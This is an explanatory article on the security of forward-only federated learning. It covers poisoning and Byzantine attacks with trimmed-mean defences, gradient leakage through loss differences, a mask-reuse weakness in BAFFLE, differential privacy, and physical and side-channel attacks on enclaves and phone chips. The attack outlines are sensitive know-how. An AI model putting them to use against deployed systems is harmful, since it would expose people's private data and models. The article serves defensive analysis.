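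Without an enclave, the client could report −1,000 or any other number. Attested code prevents this because it calculates the number itself and encrypts it before the owner can change it. The owner might still produce an extreme number by supplying extreme data. For example, entering $x=200$ and $y=5$ gives a loss difference of 47,600. The enclave should therefore reject impossible inputs, such as pixel values outside the normal range, and cap the contribution of any single example.

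The server can also defend itself when it combines the reports. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization* (Neto, Bakshi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CyBeR-0, a forward-only method that tolerates clients sending arbitrary numbers. For each perturbation, the server discards the largest and smallest reports and averages the rest, which gives the *trimmed mean*. If five clients report 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 203.3, but the trimmed mean is 4.2.

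A careful attacker will avoid reporting an extreme value such as 1,000. In the strongest attack that Neto and colleagues tried, the malicious clients know every honest report. They all report one of the smallest honest values when the honest average is positive, and one of the largest when it is negative. These reports look normal but pull the average in the wrong direction.

A later version of the work, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025), helps distinguish what an enclave prevents from what it doesn't. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar trained a simple digit classifier with 40 clients, 10 of them malicious, and 64 perturbations. Ordinary federated averaging reached 91.0% accuracy without an attack. The table shows accuracy under attack when the server used a trimmed mean.

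| Attack | What the malicious clients do | Forward-only | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Train on wrong labels | 87.6% | 80.8% |
| A Little Is Enough | Send false reports tuned to get past the trimming | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Sign flipping | Reverse the sign of their reports | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| Fall of Empires | Send false reports tuned to push the average the wrong way | 69.9% | 41.7% |

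An enclave does not weaken label flipping, but attested code would block the other three attacks, which need false reports. In this test, an enclave on every client would have raised forward-only accuracy under the worst of these attacks from 69.9% to 87.6%. The real benefit may be smaller, because label flipping is crude and a cleverer attacker could choose data that do more damage.

Egger and colleagues also tried averaging each client's report with those of its nearest neighbours before trimming. They write that this improved results against every attack not specifically designed to defeat it, but in their table accuracy under sign flipping fell from 71.2% to 59.2%. An attack tailored to the extra step reduced accuracy to 58.9%.

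Fine-tuning a language model was more robust. With 3 malicious clients out of 12, the worst attack reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 91.6% on film reviews and from 84.3% to 76.1% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Uneven data can make attacks much more damaging. When Neto and colleagues gave each client different labels, malicious clients reduced accuracy on SNLI from 84.6% to 60.1%. Trimming is risky when data is uneven because an honest client with unusual data looks like an attacker.

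All these experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether trimming would stop a backdoor. Like the filters described earlier, trimming is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. Neto and colleagues acknowledge a tension between privacy and robustness and describe their own method's privacy as weak. An operator could try to get both by running the trimmed mean in an enclave on the server.

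### What the loss differences tell the server

So far we have assumed that the attacker is the phone's owner, but the server could attack too. Encrypting the client's reports makes an attack by the server harder to detect, because the owner can no longer see what the phone sends.

Let $g$ be the gradient of one client's loss. The server knows every perturbation $\delta_k$, and if it can read the client's individual reports, it also knows

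$$\Delta\ell_k \approx 2\,\delta_k^{\top} g, \qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Each report is one linear equation about the gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, the perturbations $(0.1,-0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.1)$ gave loss differences of −0.4 and 1.2. Writing the unknown gradient as $(a,b)$, the server has

$$2(0.1a-0.2b)=-0.4, \qquad 2(0.2a+0.1b)=1.2,$$

and the solution is $(2,2)$, the exact gradient. In that model the gradient is a multiple of the input, so the server also learns that the two values in the client's private example are equal.

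When there are more weights than perturbations, the equations determine only the gradient's *projection*, the part that lies in the space spanned by the $K$ perturbations. For 300,000 weights and 500 perturbations, the projection is typically about 4% as long as the gradient.

That may be enough for a server to test a guess that a client holds a particular record. The server can calculate the 500 loss differences for that record and correlate them with the client's report. With a batch of 32 examples whose gradients are equally long and unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.18 if the record is in the batch, while chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.04 if it isn't. The test gets weaker with larger batches, and if a client averages over 5,000 examples, one round would reveal almost nothing about any of them.

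The comparison works because random projections roughly preserve the angles between gradients. Egger and colleagues rely on the same property to detect malicious clients from a few numbers.

Reconstructing an unknown record is harder. *GUIDE* (2025) describes the usual method, which searches for inputs and labels that would produce the update the server received. Here the server would search for data that produce the same loss differences. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values, so 500 numbers are too few on their own, but Feng and colleagues used up to 5,000 perturbations in some experiments. The server could also collect numbers over several rounds, or use a generative model to rule out unrealistic images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attacks on ordinary gradients already use both techniques, and that researchers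 have extended them to large batches and text.

An attack can also adapt to a defence. *Learning to Invert* (2022) trains a network to reconstruct data from gradients, applying the defence to the training gradients first. The server could do the same with loss differences, since it has the model and the perturbations and can generate as many training pairs as it likes. But results for full gradients may not carry over to a small projection of them. Even for full gradients, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions.

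### The leakage experiment in BAFFLE

To test whether loss differences leak private data, Feng and colleagues calculated them for real images and for random noise with made-up labels, using 500 perturbations. The two distributions were hard to tell apart, and the appendix to *BAFFLE* concludes that an attacker would struggle to get anything useful from the outputs.

The projection argument shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. For any fixed batch of data, the loss differences are close to normally distributed around zero, and a histogram of them reveals only the length of the gradient. But the server also knows which perturbation produced each loss difference.

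Suppose another client in the two-weight example has the gradient $(2,-2)$. The same two perturbations give it loss differences of 1.2 and 0.4, while the first client's were −0.4 and 1.2. Over many perturbations, the two clients' histograms would be identical because their gradients have the same length. Yet the server could solve for each gradient, and the two point in different directions.

Another, simpler objection is that these numbers are all the server uses from the clients to train the model, so they must contain information about the clients' data. Feng and colleagues call the experiment heuristic.

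### One mask or many

The masks in *BAFFLE* are meant to keep the server from seeing individual reports. In the published algorithm, client $c$ has a single mask, $\epsilon_c$, with no index for the perturbation. If this notation is literal, the client adds the same number to all $K$ of its loss differences.

A mask gives very little protection if the client reuses it. If a client's loss differences are 1.2 and −0.4 and it adds 0.45 to both, it uploads 1.65 and 0.05. The server subtracts one from the other and gets 1.6, the same as without the mask. From 500 uploads, the server can compute 499 independent differences, so the mask hides only one number's worth of information. The server can also estimate the mask by averaging the uploads, because the loss differences average roughly zero.

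This may be a notation problem. The paper prints the mask in bold, as it does vectors, so the symbol could stand for a list of $K$ separate masks. The secure aggregation protocol it cites also masks each entry of a vector separately. Anyone implementing the method should generate a fresh mask for every number, which the clients can do with little overhead from shared seeds.

### Adding noise for differential privacy

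Even with correct masks, the server obtains the sum of the clients' reports, and the finished model may reveal something about the people in its training data. *Differential privacy* limits both kinds of leakage. Its basic form guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and the factor is 2.7 for $\varepsilon=1$ and 55 for $\varepsilon=4$. Many methods also allow a tiny probability of exceeding the limit.

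Forward-only training already uses random perturbations, so researchers have asked whether it needs extra noise to protect privacy. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan, 2025) proves that training without it is not differentially private in general, even for some well-behaved loss functions. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (Wang and Tang, 2026) obtains a differential privacy guarantee from the perturbations' randomness alone, for a particular algorithm in which computers exchange their current solutions.

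These results are compatible, since a method can be private under specific conditions without being private in general. But neither gives much reason to think *BAFFLE* is private, because its server chooses the seed and so knows the perturbations. To the server, the only randomness in a client's loss differences is the choice of batch.

The client therefore has to add noise. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, do this in three steps:

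1. Calculate the loss difference for each example and clip it to the range from $-C$ to $C$.
2. Add up the clipped values, then add random noise in proportion to $C$.
3. Use the noisy total to decide how far to move along the random direction.

Suppose $C=1$ and three examples have loss differences of 0.8, 0.3 and −5. Clipping turns the last into −1, so the total is 0.1, and without that example it would be 1.1. No example can change the total by more than 1, so noise several times that size makes it hard to tell whether any given example was included. Clipping also limits how much damage a poisoned example can do.

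DP-SGD, the standard method for private training with backpropagation, clips each example's whole gradient and adds noise to every entry. Forward-only training moves the model along a randomly chosen direction, and the data affect only how far it moves. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) points out that noise in any other direction would be wasted.

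The table shows how much this reduces performance. The scores are for a 13-billion-weight language model that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a question-answering test. The model scored 46.2 before fine-tuning. The last two columns come from a separate membership inference test, which used planted records that were easy to detect. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

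| Privacy level | SQuAD score, forward-only | Membership AUC, forward-only | Membership AUC, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 80.1 | 0.532 | 0.548 |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 82.3 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| $\varepsilon=4$ | 83.9 | 0.556 | 0.615 |
| No added noise | 86.9 | 0.714 | 1.000 |

Forward-only training without noise leaked less than backpropagation, but the attack still did far better than guessing. Adding noise brought the attack's success close to that of guessing, but lowered SQuAD scores by 3 to 7 points. With only 250 training examples, the drop at $\varepsilon=1$ was 11.5 points, because each example has more influence on the result.

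At $\varepsilon=1$ on SQuAD, DP-SGD scored 82.1, about the same as the forward-only method. DP-SGD scored higher than the forward-only method when there were more data. Tang and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 105,000 examples from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. At $\varepsilon=3$, DP-SGD reached 87.4% and the forward-only method reached 79.9%.

Gong and Li found a similar weakness and reduced it with public data. One of their methods mixes the private estimate with an exact gradient from public examples, and another perturbs the weights only in directions derived from such gradients. All their variants were more accurate than *DPZero* (2023), an earlier private forward-only method, on four image and text tasks. They also beat the best backpropagation methods when the privacy requirement was strict. In a federation, the server could calculate the public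 gradients, so the clients would still need only forward passes.

Using many perturbations, as *BAFFLE* does, makes the gradient estimate more accurate but doesn't reduce the privacy noise in it. Gong and Li explain that measuring the same examples in $q$ directions requires $q$ times the noise variance in each measurement. With 500 perturbations, the noise in each measurement needs about 22 times the standard deviation. Averaging the measurements only brings the noise back to its level with one perturbation.

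The training data in these experiments was all in one place. In a federation of 100 clients that don't trust the server, each client could add enough noise to protect its own report, but the total would then contain 10 times as much noise as a trusted server would need to add. Secure aggregation avoids this by letting each client add a tenth as much, but only if the masks are sound. If a mask were repeated, the server could cancel it by subtracting one upload from another, leaving a client's numbers with only a tenth of the noise needed to protect them.

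## Can an enclave be trusted on a device the attacker owns?

Training inside an enclave hides the model only while the enclave's isolation holds. Chip makers built their server enclaves for data centres, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that these enclaves rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. A federated learning client may instead be a phone that the attacker owns, with no trusted operator to protect it.

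### An attacker with the hardware and plenty of time

A cloud provider that tampered with its customers' enclaves would risk its business, but a phone's owner can spend months attacking the enclave, ruin a few phones and buy more. They can also save the encrypted model and wait for someone else to publish a flaw in the enclave.

One successful attack is enough to leak the model, because every client holds the same one. Suppose a million phones hold it, and each owner independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the enclave. The expected number of leaks is ten, and the chance that nobody succeeds is about 1 in 22,000. With ten hospitals and the same odds, the chance of any leak is about 1 in 10,000.

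Chuang and colleagues showed the danger of sharing a key across enclaves by attacking Secret, a blockchain whose confidentiality depends on one master key that every validating computer keeps in its enclave. The private key they extracted from a single computer's enclave was enough to get the master key for the whole network.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation report shows that someone with a genuine hardware key signed a measurement of the right code. It doesn't show whether the key has been extracted from the chip or whether the device's owner has falsified the data. Because the hardware usually measures code as it loads, the report also doesn't show whether an attacker later changed how the program behaves.

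Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) address misbehaviour during training in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. Their system, Sentinel, works like this:

1. The operator adds code to the training program that tracks the order in which its parts run and how it uses important values, such as weights, gradients and losses.
2. A recorder inside the client's TrustZone enclave stores this information during training.
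3. The enclave signs the record together with the model update and a fresh challenge from the server, so the client can't reuse an old report.
4. The server compares the record with what the program should have done, and discards the update if they don't match.

Sentinel runs training outside the enclave. This avoids the memory problem, since training a small MobileNet on a Raspberry Pi took more than 1 GB, but it also lets the owner read the weights. Sentinel protects the server from tampered updates but does nothing to prevent theft or evasion.

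In tests with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the success of backdoor attacks to 0% in all eight comparisons, while plain averaging left it between 8% and 71%. That result is less surprising given that the attacks hijacked the program or replaced its update, which the recorder is designed to detect. On the Raspberry Pi, recording added about 9–20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also say that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under attacks meant to degrade the model, but a statistical filter did better in three of the four comparisons on CIFAR-10.

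The paper also claims protection against data poisoning. Sentinel makes the data read-only once the program has loaded them, so it can catch later changes but not examples the owner mislabeled beforehand. It also trusts some privileged code outside the enclave, such as the code that controls access to memory. An owner with root access might be able to change that code. The design therefore protects better against malware on an honest owner's device than against a dishonest owner.

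### Auditing an enclave on the server

Clients can also use attestation to check the server. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) does this with an enclave on the server that sums the clients' updates and adds noise for differential privacy. The training method links each round's noise to that of earlier rounds, which reduces the total amount needed.

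The enclave has to save its state in case it crashes, and a dishonest server can start two copies from the same saved state. Suppose the next noise value is 10 and one client's update is 4. The server runs the round once with that client and gets 14. It runs the round again with only clients it controls, which all send zero, and gets 10. The difference, 4, is the client's private update.

To prevent this, the enclave picks random clients as auditors and continues only if enough of them sign its current state. An honest auditor never signs the same state twice. With 100 auditors and a threshold of 80, two copies would need 160 signatures, so at least 60 auditors would have to be dishonest and sign for both. The system keeps working if up to 20 auditors drop out. Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors a federation of 10 million clients would need for 10,000 rounds, allowing a 1 in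 100 million chance that the privacy protection fails and the same chance that dropouts halt the training. The number of auditors needed depends heavily on how many clients are dishonest or unreliable, but each audit requires only a small, constant amount of work from a client.

This protects clients from the server, and Takagi and Hasegawa leave side channels outside their threat model. It provides little evidence of how well a client's enclave would protect the server's model.

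An owner can also restore old saved states. If a phone's enclave allows 1,000 predictions a day and saves the count on the phone's disk, the owner can back up the file when the count is zero and restore it after every 1,000 predictions. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the same problem for enclaves that limit password attempts. A trusted counter that can only increase would prevent this. During training, the server can supply the current round number instead, but a phone that makes predictions offline needs its own counter.

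### Side channels

A *side channel* reveals a secret through some effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. For example, if a program repeats a step a secret number of times, an attacker can work out the number from its running time. Li and colleagues also describe leaks through the order in which a program accesses memory and through its network traffic.

Many side-channel attacks require little more than the attacker's time and software running on the same machine. A client's owner is well placed to try them because the owner controls the operating system. *SGX.fail* reports that researchers have demonstrated hardware attacks, a category that includes side channels, against nearly every TEE deployment. Its examples of TEEs include Arm TrustZone, Intel SGX and AMD SEV.

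HyperTheft (2024) extracted neural network weights by observing encrypted memory, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Some memory encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value, so an observer without the key can tell when a value repeats. AMD responded to earlier attacks of this type by hiding the scrambled values from other software on its Zen 5 server processors, but that doesn't stop someone who can observe the memory hardware directly.

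### Flaws in phone enclaves

*Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (Ledger, 2025) describes a physical attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a recent chip found in many Android phones. Ledger sells cryptocurrency hardware wallets, so it has a commercial interest in showing that phones are insecure, but its account is detailed and MediaTek did not dispute it.

The researchers opened the phone and used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the chip as it started. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded 0.1–1% of the time, so an attacker would need about 2 to 17 minutes on average. A successful attempt gave them full control at the processor's highest privilege level, above Android. That should include access to TrustZone, although the researchers didn't try to extract a model. The work took Ledger's specialists about three months. Ledger gives no price for the equipment, but it had released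 the designs as open source. MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip not designed for uses such as finance.

A second attack needed only a laptop and a cable. According to Android Authority, Ledger's researchers broke into a CMF Phone 1 in 45 seconds without starting Android, and could recover its PIN and decrypt its storage. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* reports their estimate that the flaw could affect 25% of Android phones. The cause was a software error in the code that starts the phone. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity because the attacker needs physical access to the phone, which its owner always has.

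MediaTek fixed this flaw. Its *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) says that phone makers had the patches at least two months earlier and that the company knew of no attacks in the wild. But an owner who wants to attack the model has no reason to install the patch. The server should therefore use attestation to refuse phones with old software, although this also excludes honest clients whose manufacturers are slow with updates.

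### Physical attacks on server processors

In 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access to a server places a small device between its processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Hardware affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to read and change it in SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 |
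| WireTap | Under $1,000 | An attestation key, within 45 minutes | Intel SGX, with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines; signing keys from inside an AMD protected virtual machine | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

The Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's inventors work, and The Hacker News (2025). The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang and colleagues, who created TEE.fail, note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

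Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one enclave's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from an Intel machine that attestation still classed as fully trusted and up to date. With it, they could sign reports for programs running without any protection. In federated learning, an attacker could use such a key to pose as an enclave, and the server would encrypt the model for them.

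Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind and that it didn't plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode detects altered memory, so it is less likely to stop TEE.fail, which reads memory without changing it. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't update the encryption on current processors. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD had no plans to fix TEE.fail because it considered physical attacks out of scope.

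### Which results apply to phones?

The server attacks are directly relevant to a federation of hospitals that run enclaves on their own machines. They don't work unchanged on phones, which use different processors and have their memory soldered in place, often on top of the processor. This doesn't prove that phones are safer, because TrustZone controls which programs can reach protected memory but doesn't necessarily encrypt it. An attacker who tapped a phone's memory might be able to read the model.

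The remedies transfer even less well to federated learning, because clients' devices stay with their owners by design. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that an enclave is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places.

Ledger recommends keeping secrets in a secure element, a separate chip built to resist physical attack. That could protect a phone's attestation key, but a secure element is far too small to run a large neural network, so the phone would still have to decrypt the model in its main processor.

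The large enclaves that make ordinary backpropagation possible are easier to attack physically than the small ones that Feng and colleagues had in mind. Intel weakened SGX's memory encryption to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues call the encryption on today's servers a step back from the older SGX on desktop and laptop chips. Forward-only training would be useful if manufacturers returned to small, strongly encrypted enclaves.

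### Do forward passes leak less than backpropagation?

There are reasons to doubt that forward-only training is much less exposed to side channels than backpropagation, even though it does fewer kinds of work and stores no activations for later. Feng and colleagues did not run their method in an enclave, so their experiments don't test this.

In an ordinary layer, the program reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values, during both the forward and the backward pass. That order reveals the shape of the network but not its weights. Information about the weights can leak when the program takes shortcuts, such as skipping activations that are zero. An owner who chose the input and can detect the skip learns something about the weights that produced the zero. This happens during the forward pass, so dropping backpropagation doesn't prevent it.

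Forward-only training also repeats the forward pass many times. With 500 perturbations tested in both directions, the enclave runs almost the same model on the same data 1,000 times per batch. If the noise in the attacker's measurements is independent from run to run, averaging the 1,000 runs reduces it by a factor of about 32. Rewriting the weights for every perturbation would also give anyone watching encrypted memory many more values to compare. Keeping the perturbations separate from the weights, as Li and Ding do to save time, would avoid that.

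A fair test would measure both methods on the same enclave over a whole training run, since forward-only training needs many more passes to reach the same accuracy.

### Pelta and BAFFLE against this record

Queyrut and colleagues exclude side channels from Pelta's threat model, as many papers on enclaves do. This lets them study the machine-learning question separately. But Pelta's attacker controls the device, and side-channel attacks are easiest from that position. Even so, recovering a vision transformer's hidden steps from specially made images, as described earlier, would probably be easier than breaking the enclave.

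In *BAFFLE*, Feng and colleagues call TEEs the ultimate defence against white-box attacks. That is too strong for a model on millions of phones, because some attacks take minutes and a manufacturer considers them out of scope. The claim is more reasonable when the attacker is malware on an honest person's phone, since malware can't open the case or attach a cable.

The enclave's value also depends on how many devices the attacker must break into. Breaking into one is enough to steal the model and prepare evasion attacks. Distorting training with false reports usually requires many clients, and breaking into hundreds of phones by hand would be slow and expensive. But a stolen attestation key could let one computer pose as hundreds of enclaves, so the server should accept only one client for each hardware key.
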